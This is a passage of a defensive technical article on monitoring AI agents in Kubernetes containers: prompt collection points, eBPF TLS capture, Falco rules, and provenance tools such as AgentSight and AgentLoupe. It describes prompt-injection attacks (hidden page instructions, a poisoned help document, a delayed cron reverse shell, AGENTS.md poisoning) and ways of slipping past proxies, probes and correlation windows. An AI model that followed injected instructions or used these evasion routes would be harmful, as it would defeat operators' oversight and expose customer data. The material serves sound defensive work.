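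The most direct way to catch an instruction that arrives later, such as one in a web page, is to screen every tool output before the model reads it. Even the best detectors miss some kinds of injection, so Liu recommends combining them with defences that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions.

Screening is less likely to catch the downloaded script. If the agent reads the script, the contents become a tool output that a detector can check. But if one shell command downloads and runs the script, the contents may never enter a prompt, and the tool output might be just a one-line message that the installation succeeded.

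### Making attacks expensive

NIST still considers guardrails useful despite Vassilev's proof, which doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. NIST's stated aim is to make that search require more resources than attackers have. It recommends that organisations keep looking for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

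The first two measures work best against attacks that depend on unusual wording, because each update blocks some wordings that used to work and the attacker has to find new ones. They do much less in the four cases here, where the attacker can write an ordinary request, such as "download this script and run it", without searching for special wording.

An operator can limit the damage even when the check misses a dangerous prompt. They can block the agent from contacting unfamiliar hosts, keep it from reading credential files, and give it only the permissions its job requires. A malicious script then has less to steal and fewer places to send it.

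## Where can prompts be read in a containerised service?

Prompt detectors and session monitors need the text of prompts, and the shop can collect it in four places. The support assistant's application assembles each prompt inside its container. A gateway, if the shop has one, forwards the prompt to the model. The model provider receives it. A sensor on the container's host can copy the text from the application's memory just before it is encrypted.

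Recording the traffic between the pod and the provider isn't enough to read prompts, because applications normally encrypt it with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites researchers who still inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's encrypted replies and reconstructed 27% of them, using the lengths of the tokens in the streamed replies. But this analysis needs models trained for each agent and provider, gives only a probable answer, and can't show which process or user sent a request.

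### Comparing the four places

| Collection point | Text it can read | Can it block? | What has to change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Whatever the developers pass on, with details of the user | Yes, if the code acts on the verdict | The application | Model calls the developers forgot, and other programs |
| Gateway or proxy | Requests and replies sent through it | Yes, and it can remove text | The address the application uses for the model | Connections that go around it |
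| Model provider | Every call to that provider's service | Yes, with the provider's own filter, but not from logs | Settings at the provider | Other providers' models, and the process behind each call |
| Host sensor | Text that passes through an encryption library it supports | Not usually, though a prototype can | A privileged sensor on every host | Unsupported libraries, and text beyond its size limit |

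Developers who collect prompts in the application have the most context. They can tell the detector which customer is asking and which part of the prompt came from a web page, but they have to add the check everywhere the application calls a model. If the agent is someone else's product, they can collect only what it makes available. CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* says the company's collector for Claude Code uses the agent's own hooks, which are points where the agent can run external code. The collector gets user prompts and tool calls, but not the model's replies or the system prompt.

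A gateway decrypts each request, checks it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the model. Kong's *CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR Request* describes a plug-in for Kong's gateway that blocks dangerous prompts with no changes to application code, though the application still has to send its requests to the gateway. CrowdStrike's gateway collectors can block or redact both requests and replies, but the one for Kong doesn't support streamed replies.

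Programs can bypass a gateway if nothing forces them to use it. In *Connection Escrow*, Gopalakrishna (2026) configured a pod to use a proxy that refused every request. The proxy stopped a call from an ordinary web client, but a program that opened its own network connection ignored the setting and delivered its data. An agent with a shell could do the same to send out stolen data or call a model the shop never approved. The shop can close this gap with a network rule that lets the pod contact only the gateway.

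The model provider can read prompts without extra software. Microsoft's Defender alerts rely on prompts collected at the provider, and CrowdStrike can import call logs from Bedrock, Amazon's model service, but only after the calls have been made. However, a provider can't see what an agent does with a reply unless the result comes back as tool output in the next prompt. An organisation that runs its own model is in the same position as a provider and can collect prompts at the model server.

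### How a host sensor copies the text

Most programs leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL. To send a prompt, the program passes the text to a library function called *SSL_write*, which encrypts and sends it. Kashyap and colleagues note that eBPF can watch functions in such libraries as well as kernel events. A small eBPF program attached to a library function is called a uprobe.

Suppose the support assistant sends a prompt that contains the product page with the hidden order. A host sensor could collect the prompt and the model's reply in these steps:

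1. The sensor searches the application and its libraries for *SSL_write* and attaches a uprobe where the function begins.
2. When the application calls *SSL_write*, the kernel runs the uprobe first. The function's arguments give the location and length of the text, so the uprobe can copy it, along with the process number.
3. A second function, *SSL_read*, decrypts the reply. The text is ready only when the function finishes, so the sensor copies it then.
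4. The sensor matches each piece of text to a connection, because an application may have several open at once.
5. An ordinary program outside the kernel puts the pieces in order, rebuilds the web request and decompresses any compressed text.
6. The same program joins up the streamed reply, which arrives a few words at a time.
7. The program extracts the system prompt, the messages and any tool calls, and passes them to a detector.

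The work is split between the kernel and software outside it because the kernel tightly limits eBPF programs. For example, each program gets only 512 bytes of stack memory, far too little to run a classifier. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor whose kernel part only looks for keywords that mark a model request or reply. Software outside the kernel decompresses and reassembles the data. Zheng and colleagues use the same approach, with an average slowdown of about 3%.

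Matching text to connections has been difficult. *eBPF TLS tracing* (Delnano, 2024) explains that early tools read the connection's number from inside an OpenSSL data structure, but the number's position changed in each of three successive OpenSSL versions. Pixie, the open-source monitoring tool that Delnano helps maintain, now records which network system call the program makes while *SSL_write* is still running. Pixie's built-in check confirmed the match 99.937% of the time, and all the failures came from five programs. The method doesn't work for programs that use OpenSSL only to encrypt data and then send it themselves.

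Sensors also limit how much text they copy. Bao and colleagues capture about 128 KiB of each encrypted record, and Gopalakrishna's prototype captures 16 KiB of each write. These limits matter for agents, which usually resend the whole conversation with every request and put the newest messages last. A sensor that kept only the beginning of a long request would keep the system prompt but lose the latest tool output, where a new injection is most likely to be. Bao and colleagues' sensor marks incomplete text, so an analyst can tell when some is missing.

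### Programs with built-in encryption

Many programs have encryption code built into the executable, so a probe attached to the shared library captures nothing from them. The sensor then has to find the encryption function inside each program, and that function may work differently from OpenSSL's.

Programs written in Go usually contain Go's own TLS code. Gopalakrishna needed a second eBPF program for them, because Go's write function has a different name and receives its arguments in different processor registers. Reading replies is harder, because the probe has to run when a function finishes. Such probes usually work by changing the address the function returns to. groundcover, a monitoring company, explains that this is unsafe in Go, which moves a program's stack in memory while the program runs. Some tools instead put an ordinary probe at every point where the function can return.

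Many Rust programs use the rustls library, which encrypts and decrypts data but leaves sending and receiving it to the application. *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF* (Sivko, 2026) describes adding support for rustls to Coroot, another monitoring tool. When a program sends data, the readable text appears before the network system call, as with OpenSSL. When it receives data, the system call comes first, so Coroot has to keep a record of the connection until the decrypted text appears. Rust function names also vary with the compiler version, so Coroot searches for fragments such as "rustls" and "Writer" instead of exact names. The usual probes work for Rust programs that use OpenSSL.

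Developers often strip function names from a finished program, so a sensor can't find the functions by name. eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes how this affected AgentSight, the tool from Zheng and colleagues. AgentSight's standard probe worked with older versions of Claude Code, which used a shared OpenSSL library, but captured nothing from a newer version that had built-in encryption and no function names. AgentSight's developers found a copy of the underlying software that still had its names, noted the first bytes of each encryption function, and searched Claude Code for the same bytes. The adapted probe captured whole conversations, including the system prompt.

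Even then, the developers at first captured other traffic but no prompts, because nobody had sent a message during the capture. They had suspected that Claude Code encrypted its conversations in some other way. After a software update, a security team would similarly be unable to tell from an empty log whether nobody had sent a prompt or the probe had broken. Sending a known test prompt from each kind of container after every update would show whether the probe still worked.

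An attacker who controls the program's code can also avoid the probe by using a different encryption library. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends reading text this way to protect an honest agent from hostile input, not to contain hostile code. This is usually enough for the web page with hidden instructions, because the support assistant's software sends the page to the model through its usual library before the model can follow the instructions.

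### Blocking from the host

A uprobe normally copies text without stopping it, so the prompt is probably on its way to the model by the time a detector has classified it. Gopalakrishna's prototype shows that a host sensor can also block prompts. The kernel redirects each outgoing connection to a relay on the same host. The relay holds the encrypted data until a classifier has scored the copied text, then either passes the data on or cuts the connection. The relay doesn't need the encryption key because it never decrypts the data.

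Gopalakrishna tested this with three programs: one that used a shared OpenSSL library, one with OpenSSL built in, and one written in Go. Each sent a harmless request, then a second on the same connection containing a string that looked like a payment card number. An early version of the relay checked only the first piece of data on a connection, and all three programs got the string through. The final version checked every write and stopped all three.

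This was a small test on one machine, with a simple placeholder classifier and requests that weren't prompts. But a prompt is also an outgoing write, so the design could probably hold one until a prompt detector had scored it. The user would have to wait for the score, as with any guardrail. If the sensor can't capture the text, the relay cuts the connection, so an update that broke the probe would also stop the assistant from reaching its model.

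### What CrowdStrike and Aqua disclose

CrowdStrike says its container sensor for Kubernetes, announced in 2026, works with applications that run "OpenAI-compatible clients and web servers" and needs no proxy or change to the application's architecture. Many other providers and model servers also accept OpenAI's request format. Customers need subscriptions to both AIDR and Falcon Cloud Security.

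The announcement doesn't explain how the sensor reads encrypted text, which programming languages and encryption libraries it supports, how much of a long prompt it captures, or whether it covers models called in another provider's format. CrowdStrike says its approach avoids added latency but gives no measurements of the sensor's overhead. In early December 2026, its *Collectors Overview*, which describes what the other collectors can read and block, didn't list the container sensor.

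A gateway that decrypts prompts can send them to the same detectors as a host sensor. CrowdStrike's own Kong plug-in, for example, checks prompts against AIDR's rules. CrowdStrike also argues that proxies can't reliably identify malicious intent because they handle traffic without understanding what prompts mean, but that applies to proxies that only forward encrypted data. The disadvantages of a decrypting gateway are that it adds a stop on the way to the model and can be bypassed.

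Aqua Security, which sells container security software, makes the stronger claim that its Secure AI product can inspect prompts from inside the workload and block harmful ones before they reach the model, without added application code or a new proxy. SiliconANGLE's *Aqua Security launches Secure AI Advisory Program to guide real-world AI protection* (2025) describes the underlying technology as based on eBPF. Aqua limits its claim to "supported" prompts and responses but doesn't define the term, give error rates, or explain how the product reads the text or holds a prompt back. Gopalakrishna's prototype shows that blocking from the host is feasible, but it doesn't show that Aqua uses the same method.

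CrowdStrike or Aqua customers could ask for a list of supported libraries and a test on their own containers. New Relic's *eBPF AI monitoring* shows that better documentation is possible. It lists the four model providers whose calls New Relic's host sensor recognises (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and Amazon Bedrock) and states that the sensor doesn't report calls to other providers as AI activity. New Relic's product measures cost and performance and isn't a prompt detector, so it doesn't show how well CrowdStrike's or Aqua's detector works.

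### Tigera's case for the gateway

In *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents*, Tigera, a Kubernetes security company, argues that prompts should instead be inspected and edited at a gateway that decrypts the traffic, because eBPF can't understand a prompt's meaning or remove part of an encrypted request. Tigera recommends eBPF for limiting which files, programs and network addresses a process can use.

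The eBPF program doesn't interpret the prompt, but a host sensor can still work because the program copies the text to ordinary software, which can run any detector the host has the computing power for. Tigera's point about removing text holds even for Gopalakrishna's relay, which can stop an encrypted request but can't rewrite it. If the shop wants to mask phone numbers before they reach the model, it needs a gateway or a change to the application.

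A host sensor suits alerting because it covers unmodified programs and records which process sent each prompt, making it easier to link the prompt to later container events. A gateway suits blocking and redaction, and it doesn't break when a developer changes encryption libraries. Tigera recommends using both, with an eBPF rule that blocks any connection to a model that bypasses the gateway.

### OpenTelemetry's records of model calls

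Many companies already collect performance data with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard and set of tools for recording what software does. A span is its record of a single operation, such as a database query. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a model call, with standard field names that let a security team search records from different applications in the same way. OpenTelemetry still marks this definition as in development.

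Telemetry that follows the OpenTelemetry standard doesn't normally include the prompt. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the model's name, the number of tokens and the server's address, but makes the messages "Opt-In". CNCFStack's copy of the specification advises against capturing user input or model output by default, partly because long prompts can slow an application down. An earlier, more permissive version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let tools capture prompts as long as users could turn this off, and gave privacy as one reason for requiring that option.

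OpenTelemetry also has its own host sensor, now available in a first stable version. OpenTelemetry says it can trace calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini and Bedrock, among others, without changes to the application. The sensor needs Linux kernel 5.8 or later, with some exceptions, and either root access or specific privileges. According to the documentation for version 0.10.0, web content capture is disabled by default and limited to 262,144 bytes in each direction. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 65,000 tokens of English, which a long agent session could exceed.

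A team can therefore have complete OpenTelemetry records with no message content for a prompt detector to score. The example in CrowdStrike's *OpenTelemetry Collector*, a guide to sending these records to AIDR, includes a setting that turns on message content recording. Even then, automatic recording for OpenAI's Python library captures only one message per request or response. CrowdStrike advises developers to write their own logging code if they want AIDR to evaluate the whole conversation.

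According to CrowdStrike's guide, when AIDR imports a tool's output from OpenTelemetry, it gives the text the role "assistant", the same role as the model's own words. This could affect accuracy, because Liu's tests showed that a wrong source label can cause many false positives in at least one detector. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its detectors use the role, so a customer would have to test whether the change matters.

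### Personal data and secrets in stored prompts

Customers give the support assistant their names, addresses and order numbers, and some paste in a password by mistake. Once the shop stores prompts for its security team, it has another copy of all that data to protect.

A host sensor can collect more than prompts. The text that eunomia-dev captured from Claude Code included the credential it uses to authenticate to Anthropic. Coroot's probes, which work on any encrypted connection, also show the queries that a program sends to its database. Before storing anything, the sensor should discard traffic unrelated to models and remove credentials from the rest, but buyers can't assume that it will. New Relic leaves prompt recording off by default, but if a customer turns it on, masking sensitive data requires a separate New Relic product.

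Prompts can also end up in records not meant to contain them. Coralogix's *eBPF application auto-instrumentation with OBI* warns that error messages from model providers may include prompt text. OpenTelemetry's sensor omits those messages unless the user requests them by name.

One compromise is to keep the text only when it has triggered an alert. Microsoft's "user prompt evidence" option does roughly this by including suspicious segments in alerts. The evidence is available in the Azure and Defender portals and through any partner products the customer has connected, so a customer that forwards alerts to another company's system should check who can read them there. Microsoft's Purview service can also store prompts and responses for audits and legal searches, but that requires a separate licence.

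CrowdStrike limits who can read prompts. Its *AIDR Overview* describes a Metadata Viewer role, which lets people see detections and details such as the user and application, but not the prompt or any sensitive values. The Data Viewer role also lets them read the content. The general Falcon Administrator role lets them change collectors and policies, but gives them only the metadata for each event.

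With only metadata, an analyst could see that a message triggered the injection detector but not that it came from a student asking what "ignore previous instructions" means. The shop could let most analysts sort alerts by metadata and have a few Data Viewers read the unclear ones. CrowdStrike also lets customers log only metadata for a particular collector, but then nobody can read the text in AIDR to check whether an alert was a false alarm.

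Redaction can also leave behind a copy of the sensitive data. In an example from CrowdStrike's guide to application collectors, a chatbot's reply contains a social security number. AIDR masks most of the number in the text it returns to the application, but the detection details in the same response include it in full. Developers who wrote AIDR's whole response to the application's log would store the full number.

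## What does container telemetry show about an AI service?

Container security tools raise alerts mainly by comparing each event with written rules or by comparing a container's behaviour with a learned record of what it normally does. Security teams can also use both methods on the Kubernetes audit log. Both work best on software that repeats a small set of actions, which an agent with a shell may not do.

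### Rules on system calls

A rule describes an event and the circumstances that make it suspicious. The shop could write this one for its support assistant:

> Raise an alert when any process in the assistant's container opens the database credential file, unless the process is the assistant's own application and started less than a minute ago.

The exception lets the application read its password at startup. If the web page with hidden instructions makes the agent run a shell command that prints the file, the shell starts a program called *cat*, which calls the kernel to open the file. The sensor passes that event to Falco with the container's name, the command and the parent processes. The rule matches because *cat* isn't the assistant's application, and the analyst can see that the application started a shell, which started *cat*.

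The one-minute limit is for agents that read files through a function in the application itself, without starting a new process. But if the application reopens the file every time it logs in to the database, the rule will raise false alarms all day. The shop would then have to drop the limit and accept that the rule won't catch files read this way.

Falco's *Default Rules* includes a similar rule for trusted programs that open sensitive files after startup. It also warns that the traditional sensitive Linux files matter less in containers, and suggests custom rules for an application's own credentials. The shop therefore shouldn't expect the standard rules to cover its database password.

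According to its documentation, Tetragon can also respond to a match by making the system call return an error without running, or by killing the process that made the call. That could prevent the theft, but a badly written rule would break the assistant.

Rules work well when the suspicious action is distinctive. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that single system-call patterns caught 90% to 100% of container attacks such as unexpected shells, credential reads and escapes. It recommends sending severe detections straight to analysts, without waiting for other evidence. That advice suits containers where shells are unexpected, but not those where an agent routinely starts them.

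### Learned patterns of normal behaviour

A behavioural baseline records what a container did during a period that the team believes was free of attacks. The simplest kind lists the programs, files and network destinations the container used, and the tool raises an alert for anything new. The shop's ordinary order-tracking service might run one program and contact one database for months, so a connection to a second database would stand out.

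Some tools also learn the order of events. STIDE, a long-established method, cuts a process's system calls into short overlapping sequences and stores the ones that occur in normal operation. It then flags activity with too many unfamiliar sequences. This can reveal an attack that no rule describes, but a software update can also produce unfamiliar sequences.

Baselines are most useful for detecting changes that would be harmless elsewhere. In *Dynamic Reasoning*, searching the combined call logs for new connections found every case of a service calling another for the first time, and worked better than any fixed pattern. This method needs the complete log, because a sample could omit the one call that matters.

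### The Kubernetes audit log

The audit log covers requests to the cluster. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that a record can show who made a request, when and from where, and which resource it involved. If the support assistant's ServiceAccount were used to request a list of the cluster's secrets, the log would record the request and the account used.

Kubernetes logs no requests unless an administrator supplies a policy file. The policy sets one of four levels for each kind of request: no record, metadata only, metadata and the request body, or metadata and both the request and the response. Metadata is enough to detect the request for secrets, and the Kubernetes sample policy uses that level for secrets. Recording the response would put the secrets in the log.

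By default, Kubernetes groups audit records before sending them to an outside system and may hold a group for up to 30 seconds, so a SIEM might receive the record of the request for secrets well after the container events that led to it. Kubernetes also drops records if the buffer fills.

In an October 2026 framework for agents on Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha recommends keeping a separate audit-log baseline for each agent's identity and raising an alert when the agent makes a new type of request, works in a new part of the cluster or makes requests at an abnormal rate. The framework also counts refused tool calls at the gateway and treats a sudden rise as a strong sign of an injection attempt.

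The audit log and the system-call record each contain details the other lacks. Falco can report that a container unexpectedly connected to the Kubernetes API server, but the connection is encrypted, so the event doesn't show whether the program requested a pod's status or every secret in the cluster. The audit log shows the request but not which process in the pod made it.

### Why agents set off ordinary alerts

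Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded the system calls of three coding agents. In one session, an agent went through five rounds of work in ten seconds. In each round, it started a new shell, ran one command and sent the result back to the model. The developer saw one answer, while the sensor recorded 64 program starts and several outbound connections.

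Many standard Falco rules would match work of this kind:

| What the Falco rule looks for | Priority | Loaded by default? | Ordinary agent work that could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitored program starts a shell | Notice | Yes | Running a short script |
| A program runs that wasn't in the container's original image | Critical | Yes | Using a tool the agent has just installed |
| An unexpected container contacts the Kubernetes API server | Notice | Yes | Checking whether a service is healthy |
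| A package manager runs in a container | Error | No | Installing a missing tool |
| A connection goes to a destination outside an allowed list | Notice | No | Opening a web page for the first time |

Falco marks the last rule as deprecated and says it "absolutely requires profiling your environment beforehand". An assistant that opens whatever product page a customer sends has no stable list of destinations to profile.

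Hernández and Lo Prete work for Sysdig, which sells monitoring built on Falco. They argue that an agent's behaviour is hard to predict because it depends more on the prompt than on the code. They therefore write rules for a few actions that are suspicious whatever the agent's task, such as reading sensitive files or launching with its safety controls switched off. Existing rules for reverse shells, which give an outsider remote control of a machine, work on agents unchanged. Sysdig says it tuned the new rules on production workloads but gives no error rates.

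Harmless and malicious agent sessions can look similar in system-call data. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own container and averaging about 3,500 events. On the system-call measurements most useful for detection, harmless and malicious sessions had the same medians. They differed only in roughly the top tenth of values, so an alert based on one count, such as the number of files opened, would catch only the more extreme attacks. Detectors that combined many system-call measurements could still distinguish attacks from harmless sessions without any other data.

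In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose detection tools against attacks that changed an agent's own memory, instructions or settings. The agents did four kinds of work, including coding and operations. Broad detection methods also flagged a substantial part of the agents' ordinary activity, while more selective methods covered only part of the range of attacks. Adjusting the detectors to each kind of work helped only modestly. These attacks are unusually hard to separate from normal work because the agent has permission to update the same files, so an attacker's change and a legitimate one can come from the same account and use the same system call on the same file. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tools record enough data but lack the context needed to distinguish the two.

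Recognising an agent by its behaviour is also difficult. *Detecting Shadow AI* compared an agent with an ordinary program that used the same script, shell and connection pattern. Only the remote service differed, so any rule that ignored the destination would flag both or neither. This matters less for the shop because it knows which pod its assistant runs in.

### Can a baseline work for an agent?

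Hirschberg (2026), in *Why Generic Container Alerts Miss AI-Specific Threats*, argues that fixed baselines can't work for agents because normal behavior changes with every prompt. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, and the article promotes an ARMO product meant to solve this problem.

The article follows an invented attack on a customer support agent through six stages. A poisoned help document makes the agent misuse a tool, explore internal services, steal a ServiceAccount token, tamper with the model's files and send out customer data. Hirschberg says an ordinary container tool would produce a potentially useful alert at only two stages, the token theft and the final data transfer. An analyst who saw only the token alert might treat it as a configuration mistake and leave it for the next maintenance round.

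The individual techniques are real, but Hirschberg doesn't measure how often container tools miss them or how often ARMO's product raises false alarms. ARMO's alternative also relies on a baseline, since it learns which tools, internal services and data sources an agent normally uses and flags new ones. Hirschberg's argument is therefore mainly against baselines of processes and connections. A support agent that starts handling a new kind of request could set off ARMO's alerts too.

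Hirschberg's attack also depends on generous permissions. The container holds a token with more access than the agent needs, and the network rules let the agent contact services it has never used. Podala Narasimha's framework removes much of that freedom:

- Each agent has its own ServiceAccount, and pods that don't call the Kubernetes API get no token.
- Code written by the agent runs in a temporary sandbox with no credentials and normally no outside network access.
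- The agent's own pod can contact only the cluster's name service, the tool gateway and the model.

These limits make unusual actions rare again. If the support assistant runs its scripts in a separate sandbox, its main pod has no reason to start a shell, so a rule that reports shells there becomes useful. Sandbox processes should not open ServiceAccount tokens, so the framework has Tetragon kill any that try. The framework also includes a rehearsed procedure for shutting down the agent.

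This suits an assistant with a narrow job, though it takes some work. The shop's assistant opens links from customers, so it can't have a short list of permitted websites. The shop could move that task to a separate pod and send the pod's traffic through an inspecting proxy. A coding agent would still install packages and start unfamiliar programs in its sandbox, so process alerts there would stay noisy, but an attacker would find less to steal.

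Podala Narasimha recommends sandboxing containers with gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in a separate program, or Kata Containers, which gives each pod its own kernel. With either sandbox, a sensor in the host's kernel may not receive the original calls. The shop should therefore try to open a token path in a test sandbox and check that the Tetragon rule responds.

Podala Narasimha designed the framework for agents that manage infrastructure, and reports no measurements of attacks stopped or false alarms raised. Hirschberg's objection still applies to a general-purpose agent with a shell, broad credentials and open network access in one container.

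### JANUS: using permissions to judge behaviour

Permissions can also help interpret the events a detector records. *JANUS* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links Kubernetes permissions to system-level events. It targets intruders who take over a pod and use its ServiceAccount to read secrets, run commands in other pods or give themselves more access.

JANUS works in three steps. It first finds the high-risk permissions that each workload holds, such as reading secrets or creating privileged pods. A model then estimates which of those permissions a process appears to be using. Li and colleagues trained this model by making real Kubernetes requests, recording the events that each one caused and confirming the request in the audit log. Finally, a detector trained only on harmless activity predicts the type of each new event from the process's history and any permission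 it seems to have used in the past second. An improbable event gets a high score:

anomaly score = −log P(observed event type)

With natural logarithms, an event to which the detector assigned a probability of 50% would score 0.7, and one assigned 1% would score 4.6. JANUS gives each process, file and network address the highest score among its events, and a new process can inherit its parent's score.

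The test data contained about 1.6 million events, with 1,535 malicious items (processes, files and network addresses) and 18,960 harmless ones. Li and colleagues compared JANUS with five earlier detectors, THREATRACE, MAGIC, KAIROS, FLASH and ORTHRUS, on the same data:

| Detector | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THREATRACE | 44.5% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 0.23 |
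| MAGIC | 6.6% | 4.8% | 10.2% | 0.08 |
| KAIROS | 62.7% | 19.0% | 21.1% | 0.32 |
| FLASH | 27.3% | 26.9% | 7.6% | 0.12 |
| ORTHRUS | 43.1% | 11.6% | 23.1% | 0.30 |
| JANUS | 57.1% | 12.3% | 27.3% | 0.37 |

JANUS had the best precision and F1, but nearly three-quarters of the items it flagged were harmless. The threshold partly explains the high false-positive rate. Li and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of scores for harmless items in a separate validation set, so about 15% of those items would exceed it.

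To measure the effect of the permissions, Li and colleagues ran the detector without them. False positives rose from 2,332 to 2,722, so the permissions had cut them by 14.3%, though some of that reduction could be chance because the comparison used a single training run. The number of malicious items caught barely changed, falling from 877 to 873. Most of JANUS's advantage over ORTHRUS in catching attacks came from letting new processes inherit their parents' scores.

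Precision would be much lower in a cluster with fewer attacks. About 7.5% of the test items were malicious. If only one in 1,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in 200 flagged items would be malicious. An analyst might not get a separate alert for each item, since one incident can involve many processes and files, but the output would still need a lot of filtering.

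Li and colleagues don't name the workloads they tested or describe any of them as an AI service. They also haven't tested JANUS on workloads or permissions absent from its training. An agent's varied behaviour might raise the false-positive rate further. If the shop followed Podala Narasimha's advice and gave its assistant no high-risk permissions, JANUS would have little permission evidence to use.

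### What a container sensor can't show

Some harm leaves no unusual trace in the container. If a user persuades the support assistant to explain how to forge a receipt, the application sends the reply as it would any other, without starting a new process or contacting a new host.

The same problem arises when an agent sends data through an approved tool. Suppose an injected instruction makes an assistant include one customer's address in an email to another. Telemetry shows the usual process connecting to the usual mail service. A very large transfer might attract attention, but Hirschberg points out that an agent can summarise or encode stolen records before sending them. Podala Narasimha adds that the model's address is always an approved destination, so sensitive data in a prompt leaves the cluster through a permitted connection.

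When a model or tool runs elsewhere, the sensor records little more than the connection to it. If an injected instruction made the assistant cancel every order in a remote database, the shop would need the database's logs, or a gateway that records each tool call and its arguments, to find out what happened.

Tool-call records don't show what a program does once it is running. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes an experimental Falco project that checks a coding agent's tool calls before they run. If the agent writes a malicious program, compiles it and starts it, Prempti receives the commands to compile and start the program, but not which files it then opens or where it connects. To get that information, a team still needs a sensor that records system calls.

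## How is a prompt tied to what the container then does?

When a prompt alert and a record of an opened credential file come from the same pod within a second of each other, they may belong to one attack or to separate requests from two customers. To find out, software has to follow a chain of events from the prompt to the file. Researchers have built such chains from process trees, timing, shared text and labels kept in the kernel. Commercial consoles mostly use a looser method, grouping alerts that share a workload, a user or a period of time.

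### AgentSight's three signals

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, is an early and clear design. It copies the agent's exchanges with its model in readable form and records system events on the same machine. A program outside the kernel then uses three signals to link each model reply to the events that followed:

- The process tree shows which processes the agent started, directly or indirectly. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a program that reads a file, AgentSight attributes the file read to the agent.
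- Timing picks out events that happen soon after a model reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Shared text connects a reply to a later system call when a file name, web address or command appears in both.

Each signal makes up for a weakness in the others. If the support assistant's application writes to its log just after the model asks for a credential file, the process tree and the timing fit both the log write and the file read, but only the credential file's path appears in the model's reply. If the attacker encodes the path so that the text doesn't match, the new process still starts within milliseconds and has the assistant as its parent.

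Zheng and colleagues claim too much when they write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". Bao and colleagues object that matching text only approximates which file or address is involved. A reply that mentions *config.json* could match any of several files with that name.

AgentSight also uses the process tree to reduce the volume of data. Its kernel programs discard events from processes outside the agent's tree, so the matching program doesn't have to process them.

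Once AgentSight has linked the events, it puts them in a prompt that instructs a second language model to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It runs in the background because making each system call wait for it would be too slow and expensive, so this design suits alerting better than blocking. As with any language-model judge, the attacker's text could mislead it.

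In Zheng and colleagues' staged attack on a coding agent, described earlier, AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37 that covered the attack from the page download to the theft of the account list. The second model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

AgentSight caught this one attack, but Zheng and colleagues don't report a detection rate or how often the second model would flag harmless sessions. Merging can also leave a long record. When six coding agents worked together on one project, 3,153 events remained.

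Zheng and colleagues have since extended the tool so that it can attach to a program inside a Docker container and export the model calls it captures in OpenTelemetry's format. A team that imported only those model calls into its SIEM would still need the process and file records to see what the agent did.

### Labels that travel with files

An attacker can get around AgentSight by delaying the harmful step. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a user tells an agent to install a job that runs every hour. The agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the standard Linux program for timed jobs. An hour later, cron starts the script, which gives an outsider remote control of the machine. AgentSight discards cron's events because cron isn't a child process of the agent, and the hour's delay is far longer than the 500-millisecond window.

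AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented in October 2026, handles this by passing a label along as events happen:

1. When an agent sends a new prompt, the kernel program gives the sending thread a numbered label. A thread is one of the parallel lines of work within a process.
2. Any process that the thread starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file receives the label.
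4. A process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
5. Network sockets, the endpoints that programs use to exchange data, pass labels on in a similar way.

In the cron attack, the script and the schedule carried the label of the prompt that produced them. Cron received the label when it opened the files, and the connection to the attacker an hour later also carried it. AgentLoupe traced the attack through 165 log entries and five model calls.

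A second test involved two sessions. In the first, the agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for standing guidance. In the second, a user made an ordinary request and the agent ran the attacker's command. The label on the file connected the two sessions.

Labels can also spread too far. If the support assistant saved every conversation in one shared file, any process that read the file could inherit a label from an unrelated customer. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and storing only a reference to the earlier one. It also blocks transfers that would replace a newer label with an older one or bring in a label from another session, but logs them so that an analyst can still see the connection.

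Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses related ones. They also didn't run AgentSight on the two attacks, but infer from its design that it would fail. They list a side-by-side test as future work. The inference is convincing for the cron attack, because AgentSight can't link an event it has discarded.

Tracking labels takes extra work. These are the slowdowns that the two teams measured on similar coding tasks:

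| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average in its own test was 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues five times, on different machines, so small differences between the columns may mean little. Labelling does explain AgentLoupe's result for compiling, which involves many file operations, because AgentLoupe added no measurable delay to that task with labelling switched off.

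### Agent-Warden's marks on processes and files

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simpler system that doesn't read prompts. It marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules. A child process inherits its parent's mark, and when a marked child exits, its parent receives the mark. A marked process also marks any file it writes, and any process that reads a marked file becomes marked. The system applies the file rules only after the read or write has succeeded, so a failed attempt to open a file doesn't pass on the mark.

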